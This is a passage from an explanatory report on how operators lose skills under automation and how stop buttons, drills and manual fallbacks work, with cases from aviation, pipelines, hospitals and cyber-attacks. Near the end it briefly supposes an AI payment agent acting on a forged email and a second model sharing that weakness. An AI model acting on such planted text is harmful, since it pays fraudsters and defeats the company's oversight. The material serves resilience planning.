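Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, compared the argument with accidents, including several he had helped investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. In one, on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, the captain and a senior colleague entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system. When alarms warned of sharp turns, they raised the turning limit and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning more and more sharply, switched the system off and steered by hand. Strauch thinks the mate was right to switch it off, but the mate's steering made the swings larger. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board, before the captain and his colleague ran back and steadied it. The mate also didn't know about the settings, so lack of information probably contributed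 as much as lack of practice.

In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours the staff blamed a "column separation", a gap in the oil inside the pipe, which operators close by raising the pressure. Turning the pumps off and leaving them off would have taken almost no skill, but the staff ran them twice, for nearly an hour and a half altogether, and pushed more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in accepted this wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons (3 million litres) escaped, and the clean-up cost over $1 billion.

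Strauch concludes that the problems Bainbridge described are unsolved and will remain so as long as no one can guarantee a fault-free system. He also acknowledges that accidents have become rarer. In the early 1980s the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he wrote, its most recent fatal airliner crash had been in 2013. Automation probably prevents many more ordinary mistakes than it causes. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, which is about how well people cope with the failures that remain.

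Accidents are also a biased sample, since faults that operators correct seldom lead to a report. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes a counterexample in which operators at Forsmark, a highly automated nuclear plant in Sweden, responded correctly to a failure. In 2006 a short circuit outside the plant disabled part of its backup power. Two of four diesel generators failed to start automatically, and the control room lost readings from the reactor, including the position of the control rods. After 22 minutes the staff connected the two generators by hand, recovered the readings and confirmed that the rods were in place.

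### How fast skills fade

Operators report losing skills. *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010), a field study of nuclear control rooms, attributes fading skill among turbine operators to a lack of practice both at work and in training. To measure such a loss, however, researchers have to test the same people twice, typically at the end of training and again after days or months without practice.

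*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results on skill decay from 8,719 people. Performance fell by 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores differ. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was exactly average after training would later do worse than about 77 per cent of newly trained people on physical tasks and 87 per cent on cognitive ones.

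This supports the idea that people forget how to think through a task sooner than they forget the movements, but the comparison has weaknesses. It averages over all periods of disuse, so cognitive tasks may show more loss only because they were tested after longer gaps. About 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories. The loss also didn't grow steadily with time. It was 1.0 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.3 after more than a year, though the last figure comes from only three results.

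Skills learned in workplace training may decay less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38, less than half the figure in the older review, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse.

The largest review so far, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results and includes only skills with a physical component. Without practice, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after 13 months. An operator who has not practised for nine months may therefore still react quickly but make more mistakes. An experiment that only times how long a driver takes to grab the wheel would miss much of that loss.

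People may lose skills even faster than these figures suggest. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a dissertation that also draws on 457 sources, points out that people relearn a skill while researchers test them. If someone's first golf putt after a long break misses by two feet but the next nine land close to the hole, the average still looks good. In an emergency, only the first attempt may count. Nearly half of the periods of disuse in his main analysis lasted a week or less, so the estimates for months and years rest on far fewer studies.

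Tatel also found that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, and real tasks better than artificial ones, although the results varied with the measure. The real tasks in his data were usually also more complex, so he could not tell which property mattered. Because he excluded purely mental tasks, his results are little evidence of how well operators retain the ability to diagnose a fault from a screen.

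### Sixteen airline pilots

Airline pilots are a useful group to study because they once learned to do by hand nearly everything their computers now do. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, used a simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. Only two ever flew with all the automatic aids off to keep in practice, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

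The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8 per cent of cases with the autopilot and 15 per cent with the automatic aids off, a difference that was not statistically significant. During a missed approach, when pilots break off a landing and climb away, they made more speed errors with some of the automation on (12 out of 32) than with it off (2 out of 32), so sharing the work with a computer may be harder than doing all of it.

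The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the whole arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards.

The researchers also introduced three instrument failures and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them.

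| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All speed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures but identified only 37, and they often got into trouble even when they had identified the failure. After the first stall warning, which means the wings are close to losing lift, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added engine power. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

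Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could only infer that the skills had decayed. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd readings. Pilots who practised this at least sometimes in training did no better than the rest, which suggests either that disuse was not the main problem or that the practice was too narrow. The pilots also worked without the help a real co-pilot would offer.

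In an older experiment that fills part of this gap, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures got significantly worse. The two studies have different weaknesses, yet both suggest that manual skills last longer than cognitive ones, which makes that difference more believable than either study could alone.

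Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they actively follow what the computer is doing. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if some pilots were less careful at everything.

### Doctors who had used AI for three months

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to mark suspicious areas on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent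 of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall of six percentage points is probably not due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5. The cause is less certain because the study was observational. Critics noted that the clinics became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still lower than the unaided rate in the earlier period. If the AI helped at all, something else was lowering detection even when doctors used it. A heavier workload could explain that equally as well as deskilling could.

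The doctors had also kept practising, doing almost half of the later examinations without AI. If the AI was responsible, it may have changed how they looked at the screen rather than made them forget what an adenoma looks like. For instance, they may have got used to waiting for a marker. A habit like that could form within weeks and might also be quicker to reverse. The study justifies regularly testing how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish how much skill they lose by using it.

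### Skills that nobody learned

A person who has lost a skill may recover it with some practice, but someone who never acquired it has to learn it from scratch. An automated workplace gets more people who never acquired the skill over time. Suppose a plant automates a task and 8 per cent of its original operators leave each year. After ten years, 43 per cent of them remain, and after 20 years, 19 per cent. Takeovers could go well for the first decade because somebody on shift usually remembers how to do the task manually, and then begin to go badly without any change in the equipment or the training.

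Automation can also hide that someone lacks a skill. Strauch describes the captain of a small airliner that crashed while approaching Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had failed his first test for each of his two positions at the airline, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and passed on the second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly these approaches, so his uneventful flights showed very little about his own ability to fly them. The aircraft's autopilot controlled the flight path but not the speed, and he let the speed drop in poor visibility until the aircraft stalled.

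In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI assistance keeps programmers from learning. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI that writes it. The assistant didn't make the work significantly faster. Developers who asked it for explanations generally learned more than those who had it write the code.

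The trial lasted a single session, so it doesn't show how developers would do after a year in a job. But random assignment makes it better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. In a larger experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish secondary school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. These students solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without a chatbot, but scored 17 per cent lower than them in a later exam where nobody had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Neither experiment measured decay, because the participants missed a chance to learn rather than losing a skill they already had.

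### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the autopilot disconnected and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night while the captain rested. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

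The speed sensors recovered within about a minute, and keeping the nose and engine power roughly where they had been would very probably have kept the aircraft flying. But the crew never recognised the stall, even after the captain came back. The alarms made the stall harder to recognise, as Strauch also notes. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right response appeared to bring the problem back.

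The accident is a clear example of a sudden handover. The automation had already disconnected, so nobody had to decide whether to override it. The crew had only minutes to diagnose a confusing fault and recover from it, with no time to build the mental picture that Bainbridge thought an operator needs.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 is much weaker evidence of skill decay, because nobody had measured how well its pilots could fly by hand in earlier years. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in manual flying at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable speed readings there, so they had probably never learned the skill they needed. Surprise and a misleading warning also contributed. Other crews had kept control after similar sensor failures on the same family of aircraft, so the handover from the autopilot was dangerous but survivable.

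### What fades at each step

The table applies the evidence to the five steps of an intervention.

| Step | Likely effect of long disuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Small if the fault is obvious or an alarm sounds | Casner and colleagues' pilots noticed 47 of 48 failures |
| Diagnose | Large | The pilots identified 37 of the 48, and the Marshall staff were wrong for 17 hours |
| Decide | Probably large, because it depends on the diagnosis | The Marshall staff restarted the pumps, but there is little direct measurement |
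| Act | Very small for a button, moderate for manual control | Hand-flying stayed mostly sound, and physical tasks decayed less in Arthur and colleagues' review |
| Recover | Large | The *Crown Princess* swung further under manual steering, and half the pilots set off repeated stall warnings |

The entry for pressing a button is an inference from how little there is to forget, since the reviews measured only trained tasks. A person still has to remember where the button is and believe they are allowed to press it. At Buncefield, several supervisors didn't know that their on-screen stop button wasn't connected.

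### Overrides for people out of practice

An override can still work after operators have lost their skills if they don't have to understand the fault to use it, as with a stop button on an escalator or a fuel tank. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Independent shutdown systems and expiring permissions require even less from the operator, but somebody must still be able to test and repair them. Technicians who rarely see these systems fail can also lose the ability to recognise a failure.

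If a shutdown takes several steps, the designer can make one button run the whole sequence. An operator who last shut down a chemical reactor by hand six years ago should not have to remember whether to stop the cooling before or after the stirrer.

Extra time also helps. Lackman and Söderlund describe international guidance under which a nuclear plant's automatic safety systems must handle foreseeable events alone for 30 minutes, so that operators don't jump to conclusions. The staff at Forsmark needed 22 minutes. But the Marshall staff had 17 hours and still misdiagnosed the problem until an employee at the site told them about the leak. More time helps only if people can find out that their first diagnosis was wrong, and they may need a second source of information to do that.

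Simple hand controls are a good backup when the automation has no power. In 1989 an explosion and fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain destroyed electrical cables and the compressed-air pipes that worked most of the valves. Each of these valves had a handwheel, so the staff could adjust them manually, and by the next day they had restored the cooling system that removed the reactor's heat. At one point the temperature had come within 5°C of the level at which the plant could have lost all cooling. It is easy to remember how to turn a wheel but harder to remember which one to turn, so the labels and diagrams beside it matter.

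Overrides that require a quick, skilful takeover are the least likely to still work once operators' skills have decayed. Examples are an aircraft that hands control back without warning and a car that gives its driver ten seconds to take over, unless the car can also stop safely by itself. Bainbridge thought that an automatic system must deal with any failure that takes only seconds, whatever that costs. If nobody can build a reliable one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

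A human veto can deteriorate without visible change. In the earlier example of a robot that proposes an action and waits for approval, acting without approval was worth 4 points. If a skilled supervisor blocks 60 per cent of harmful actions and 20 per cent of good ones, waiting is worth 9 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.4 = 5.2. If the supervisor's skill fades until they block only 30 per cent of harmful actions but still 20 per cent of good ones, waiting is worth 9 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.7 = 3.7. Waiting is now slightly worse than acting without approval, although the supervisor rejects proposals nearly as often as before. The organisation would notice the decline only if it sometimes tested the supervisor with proposals whose quality it already knew.

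Restarting needs at least as much protection as stopping. At Marshall, people who had misunderstood the alarms were free to turn the pumps back on. It would have been safer to keep the pumps locked off until somebody had checked the pipe itself. At the company whose AI agent pays suppliers, the clerk can still press the stop button after years of doing nothing else. But somebody has to investigate and repair the damage before the agent runs again, and pay the suppliers by hand until then. If everyone who knew how to do this work has left, the company can stop the agent safely but may feel forced to restart it before anyone knows what went wrong.

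## Practice and working without the system

Training can slow the loss of skill, but some kinds of practice preserve the wrong skills. Even a well-trained person may hesitate to stop a system if the organisation can't manage without it. A hospital that switches off its computers must still treat patients, and a company that halts its payment agent must still pay its suppliers.

### How often to practise

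Suppose the accuracy gained in training halves every 6.5 months without practice, in line with the largest review of physical skills, and each practice session fully restores it. Just before the next session, an operator who practises every three months would have 73 per cent of the gain left, compared with 53 per cent for one who practises every six months and 28 per cent for one who practises once a year. Skill at many real tasks probably fades more slowly, but an annual refresher still looks too infrequent for anything difficult.

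The table matches each method to the steps of an intervention. The intervals are rough judgements based on the decay figures and common practice.

| Method | Steps it mainly preserves | Reasonable interval | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator session | Diagnose, decide and act | 3 to 6 months | Instructors, and time away from work |
| Manual operation during normal work | Act | Weekly or monthly | More work for colleagues, and more small errors |
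| Live shutdown drill | Act and recover | Monthly for software, yearly for a large plant | Lost output, and some risk of a real accident |
| One clear action with a preset limit | Decide and act | A yearly reminder, plus equipment tests | Unnecessary stops |
| Guided recovery | Diagnose and recover | A yearly walk-through, and after any change | Keeping the instructions correct |

None of these does much for noticing, except a simulator session or drill that starts without an announcement.

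### Simulators and surprise

A simulator lets a crew practise failures that would be too dangerous to create in a real aircraft or reactor. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures. When these events occurred as they had in training, the pilots responded well and similarly. When the events were unexpected, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Pilots who know that the engine will fail on take-off therefore get more practice at the movements than at diagnosis. Instructors can vary the timing and symptoms without using more simulator time.

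American reactor operators train much more than most airline pilots, who typically spend only a few days a year in a simulator. The operators' requalification programme repeats at least every two years, with a simulator test every year. They practise some tasks annually, including start-ups, shutdowns and the loss of cooling water, and others every two years. Many plants send each crew to training for about one week in five or six. Four crews working 42 hours each cover the 168 hours in a week, but a plant needs a fifth or sixth crew to allow for training and leave.

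Pilots can get some practice at flying manually on ordinary flights, but reactor operators do not shut down a working reactor for practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions were suitable. But in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often pilots did it.

Hand-flying preserves manual flying skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The researchers didn't assign pilots to fleets, so other differences may have contributed to the results.

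If pilots switch off only the autopilot, the flight computer still navigates, so they don't practise navigating. That was the weaker skill in Casner and colleagues' test of Boeing 747 pilots. Airlines would get more from the same flights if pilots sometimes navigated without the computer too, in clear weather and light traffic. The other pilot would have more to monitor, which is a good reason not to do this at a busy airport.

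Requalification covers the weaker steps better, because a crew has to work out from its instruments what has failed. The evidence that this improves interventions is mostly indirect, since it would be hard to justify giving some reactor crews less training for comparison. Airlines probably can't give every pilot nine or ten weeks of training a year, but they could copy the fixed list of tasks and the record of who has done them.

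### Drills on the real equipment

Practice on a simulator won't show operators that the real stop button isn't wired up. At Buncefield, the on-screen button wasn't, and a single live test would have shown this.

The procedure around a stop can also break, for example when somebody changes a password or the only person who knows the bank's emergency number leaves. If this happens on average once every two years and only a drill reveals it, a yearly drill leaves the procedure broken about 21 per cent of the time. A monthly drill reduces that to 2 per cent. For the payment company, halting the agent for ten minutes on a quiet morning each month would take two hours a year.

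Live drills on heavy equipment are much riskier. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2001 that lifeboat accidents had killed 12 merchant seafarers in ten years, all during drills or tests. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down, after operators had disabled several protections. A plant can reduce the risk by drilling during a planned shutdown, or by moving a valve only part of the way. A partial drill tests less, so staff also need an occasional full shutdown, preferably one the plant needs anyway.

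### Making the job easier

Designers can also reduce how much people have to remember. A bystander still has to notice a collapse and fetch an automated external defibrillator, but the machine then analyses the patient's heart rhythm, determines whether a shock is appropriate and gives instructions. In a 1999 trial using a mock cardiac arrest, Gundry and colleagues compared 15 untrained eleven- and twelve-year-olds with 22 ambulance staff. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock, compared with 67 for the ambulance staff, and all the children placed the pads acceptably.

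The defibrillator combines a preset threshold with one clear action. A preset threshold alone is weaker because people can ignore it, as most pilots do when an approach is unstable.

Recovery usually takes too many steps to be handled by one button, but written guidance helps. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) gave 17 operating-theatre teams simulated emergencies, such as massive bleeding, some with checklists and some without. The teams missed 6 per cent of the important steps with checklists and 23 per cent without them. The participants were practising professionals, so guidance can help even people whose skills haven't faded. Checklists are less useful for faults that their writers didn't foresee, and staff still have to choose the right checklist.

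### Closing the breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to cut off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes how the attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They erased computers, scheduled an outage of backup power supplies and ruined the software in devices that carried commands to the substations. They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

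Field staff went to the substations, switched them to manual operation and closed the circuit breakers. In an earlier account, SANS reported that this restored all services in three to six hours. The distributors had breakers that worked without the central computers, people who could reach them, and presumably some way to coordinate the order of closing them. SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way.

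The distributors had restored the electricity but could not yet control it normally. An American government report two months later found that they were still operating under constraints. Manual operation also takes many people. If each of the 30 substations that the attackers disconnected at one distributor needed two people on each of three shifts, the company would need 180 people a day to do the work of a few dispatchers at screens.

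Speed therefore depends on preparation. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access and isolate the control system from other networks, and planning for manual-only operation. Cutting the connection early might have kept the attackers from opening more breakers, but a utility can do that only if it is ready to send people out.

### A ring binder and some pensioners

When ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays, struck the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019, the company shut down its own network. Most of its factories could keep running because the machines did not depend directly on the company's shared computer platform. But according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, staff had lost the customer lists and order books, and some searched wastepaper baskets for printouts.

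A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, was largely unaffected by the cyber-attack because its sales manager distrusted the computers. He printed all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder, so he had a copy from the day before the attack. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes how a plant in Hamburg relied on printed lists of 16,000 spare parts, which staff had prepared months earlier as part of an emergency plan. In Britain, technical staff drew plans with pencils and rulers and faxed them.

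Missing skills were harder to replace than missing documents. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, told the Authority that the company had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody on staff had ever run them manually. Retired employees came back to help. Molland thought headlines about pensioners saving Hydro were exaggerated, but concluded that the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and that some manual controls were worth restoring.

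Hydro had practised responding to cyber-attacks, but not on this scale. Most of the company worked without its usual systems for six to eight weeks, and its documented losses exceeded NOK 800 million. Hydro says most of its business areas kept production close to normal through labour-intensive manual work, while its extruded aluminium business suffered the largest losses. Its hydropower stations escaped the attack and didn't need a manual fallback, because Norwegian preparedness rules had required the company to keep them on separate systems.

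### Nine days on paper

Hospitals can't make patients wait six weeks. In February 2026 ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center, which took down all its computer systems as a precaution. Lyngaas (2026), in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*, reports that its doctors practice working without computers. Its emergency rooms stayed open, but all 35 clinics closed. *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a man with lymphoma who drove three hours for chemotherapy and couldn't get it.

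The medical centre cancelled elective surgery and scheduled appointments for nine days. The Winona Times' *UMMC revenue tumbled after February cyberattack* reports that about 650 operations were delayed and that staff worked without Wi-Fi or phone lines, some using paper charts for the first time in their careers. Operating revenue for the month was $34.2 million (18 per cent) below budget, though managers expected to recover some of the shortfall later. The drills may have helped the hospital keep emergency care going, but it still could not do its normal amount of work.

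*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measured how such outages affect patients by linking American ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent. If three in every 100 such patients would normally have died, an increase of that size would raise the number to about four.

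Studying patients who were already in hospital before an attack avoids one source of bias. An attacked hospital may send ambulances elsewhere, which changes how ill its new patients are but doesn't affect who was admitted earlier. For their estimates of patient volume, Neprash and colleagues used hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later as a comparison group, which reduces the chance that differences between vulnerable hospitals and the rest explain the results. The study measures the combined effect of the disruption, so it can't separate the danger of paper records from that of missing scans or broken phones.

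*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites the same research as estimating 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. The review also reports that doctors who lost a chemotherapy system had to reconstruct doses from memory, and that staff who didn't record an allergy on admission were unlikely to discover it later on the ward.

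Staff who remember working on paper are an advantage when systems fail, but their numbers are shrinking. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey of trainee surgeons that Zhao and colleagues conducted after an attack on a trauma centre. Trainees who were good with digital processes struggled with manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them during the disruption. An annual shift on paper would let trainees learn manual processes outside an emergency.

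In February 2024, Romania's cyber-security agency took more than 100 hospitals off the internet to contain an attack that had infected 26. Business Today's *No screens, no systems*, relaying a BBC report, says that staff turned to paper and offline spreadsheets, and that some doctors thought it helped that the country had digitised recently, because people still remembered the older methods. Recent backups also helped, and most hospitals were close to normal within five days. Nobody reported deaths or serious harm. This is encouraging but weak evidence that patients were safe, since a moderate rise in deaths may show up only in a statistical comparison.

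Hospitals whose systems fail also rely on neighbouring hospitals. Straw and colleagues report that at hospitals near one attacked hospital, the rate of survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent. The study probably included few patients, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Rural hospitals have less help nearby. A faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed computers worldwide in July 2024, and Tully, Rao and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they monitored (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). A plan to send patients to another hospital is much less useful if that hospital uses the same software.

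### When AI did the work

The Ukrainian crews, Hydro's pensioners and Romania's doctors had all learned the manual methods before they needed them. An organisation that gives a whole job to AI may have people with that knowledge for only a few years afterwards. If it built a service around AI from the start, it may never have had paper forms or hand controls for it.

Suppose the payment company once had 20 clerks who each paid 60 invoices a day, or 1,200 altogether. It now has an AI agent and three clerks. If the agent stops, the clerks can pay 180 invoices a day at their old speed, so after ten working days 10,200 are overdue. Keeping 17 more clerks in reserve would be far too expensive. But if only one invoice in ten is urgent, the three clerks can pay all 120 urgent ones each day. They need a current list of urgent suppliers, with checked bank details, kept somewhere the agent can't alter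 it, such as the sales manager's ring binder.

Automation can also increase the amount of work. If cheap processing has let the company grow to 6,000 invoices a day, 600 of them are urgent, and the three clerks can pay less than a third of those. A fallback plan that worked when the company introduced the agent may therefore fail two years later, even if the clerks are just as capable. The company should recheck the plan as the workload grows.

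Incidents would provide better evidence on such plans than surveys. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a 2026 survey by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, and the question was about stopping an agent, not working without one. ITPro's interviewees, who also work for security vendors, advise firms to list which processes depend on which models and to arrange alternatives. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how many firms have done this or whether the alternatives work.

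Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is a more useful test case because global access didn't return for 19 days. A company can ask which of its jobs would have stopped in that time, who would have done them, and whether those people could still log in to the older software. It can then test its answers by working that way for an afternoon. A plan that covers only a two-hour outage would probably miss the problems that appear when staff become exhausted and the backlog grows.

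### A second system instead of people

Manual fallback can be dangerous as well as expensive. According to ARIA (2011), France's database of industrial accidents, keeping old manual devices beside automated systems creates risks. For example, if someone leaves a hand-operated bypass open around an automatic valve, liquid keeps flowing through the bypass after the valve closes. People also make mistakes in manual work they rarely do, and in a hospital or an aircraft these mistakes may do more harm than a well-tested backup computer would.

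Cost can also be a reason to choose a second system. In the payment example, suppose a long outage happens once every five years and costs £500,000, or £100,000 a year on average. Five reserve clerks at £40,000 each would cost twice that, even if they prevented the whole loss. Keeping a second AI model ready to take over would cost £30,000 a year and, if it worked in two outages out of three, would prevent about £67,000 a year in losses. Giving the three existing clerks a day of manual practice every quarter would cost only about £2,000 a year, so the company can reasonably do both.

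The second system has to be different enough to survive whatever disabled the first. The Space Shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running software written by another contractor, in case a mistake in that shared software disabled all four. But programmers who work independently can still make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

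Two AI models may share a cloud provider, much of their training data and a vulnerability to the same persuasive text. That shared vulnerability matters little if the first model is merely offline, and the second is then a good reserve. But if the company stopped the first model for acting on a forged email, the second may act on it too, so it is a poor reserve. The company then needs a reserve that doesn't interpret emails, such as ordinary payment software, and a clerk who still knows how to check new bank details.

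## Rules for stopping machinery, vehicles, plants and trading systems

A company's industry largely determines whether it has to drill its staff, or even test its stop button. Five questions make the rules easier to compare. Must a stop exist? Who may use it? Must it be independent of the normal controller? Must the people who use it prove their skills are current? Must anyone test the stop and the fallback?

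### Machines, including ones that learn

Perez notes that under the ISO 13850 standard, an emergency stop "shall override all other functions". The standard is voluntary, but European law makes much of it compulsory. From 20 January 2027, manufacturers will have to follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. Most machines will need at least one emergency stop that people can see, reach quickly and use in every operating mode. Handheld machines are exempt, as are machines that a stop button would not make safer. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The regulation doesn't reserve the button for trained staff.

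The regulation also covers "self-evolving" machines, whose behaviour changes as they learn. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If software makes safety decisions, the machine must record data about those decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. According to the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components that use this kind of machine learning, so the manufacturer can't certify them itself.

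Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors, have a supervisor instead of a driver. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe place, and must receive enough information to see when this is necessary. The machine must not run if the supervisory function is off. This rule covers a lost connection, but not a supervisor who stops responding. Under another clause, quoted from a copy of the regulation hosted by Certifico, designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". That clause would be hard to satisfy if the supervisor had to watch the machine constantly, so manufacturers will presumably have to provide alerts.

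All these duties fall on the manufacturer. A separate European directive requires employers to train the people who use work equipment and to inspect any equipment that could become dangerous through wear, but it doesn't require them to retest those people.

### Who may shut down a refinery

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the main American rule for hazardous plants, published in the eCFR, requires employers to write emergency shutdown procedures that state when a shutdown is necessary and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. The wording leaves doubt about whether an operator may shut down a unit against a manager's wishes, because responsibility for a shutdown may not include the authority to start one.

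California's refinery rule removes most of that doubt. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, the written procedures must grant qualified operators the authority to shut down a process, partially or completely. Employers must also have stop-work procedures that divide the power to intervene as follows:

- Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
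- Any worker may recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit.
- The qualified operator in charge may order one.

A contractor who sees a dangerous leak can't shut down the unit alone. This is sensible where a shutdown has to follow a safe sequence, but it makes the contractor depend on the operator's judgement. The employer must document every recommendation and every shutdown, so if an operator ignores a warning, there is a record that they received it.

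The rule also limits how long people can investigate a leak while the process runs. Before letting employees near the leak, the employer must isolate the leaking equipment, shut down and depressurise the process, or have already set conditions for handling the leak that are at least as safe. In the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, staff kept the unit running while they looked for the source of a pipe leak, and the pipe ruptured. Chevron had a stop-work policy, so the authority to stop was not enough by itself.

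California also has stricter rules for restarting. The federal rule requires a safety review before starting a new or significantly modified plant. California also requires a review after an unplanned shutdown, which must confirm that the equipment works and that emergency procedures are in place. A similar review at Marshall, where pipeline staff twice restarted the pumps during a leak, might have led someone to inspect the pipe.

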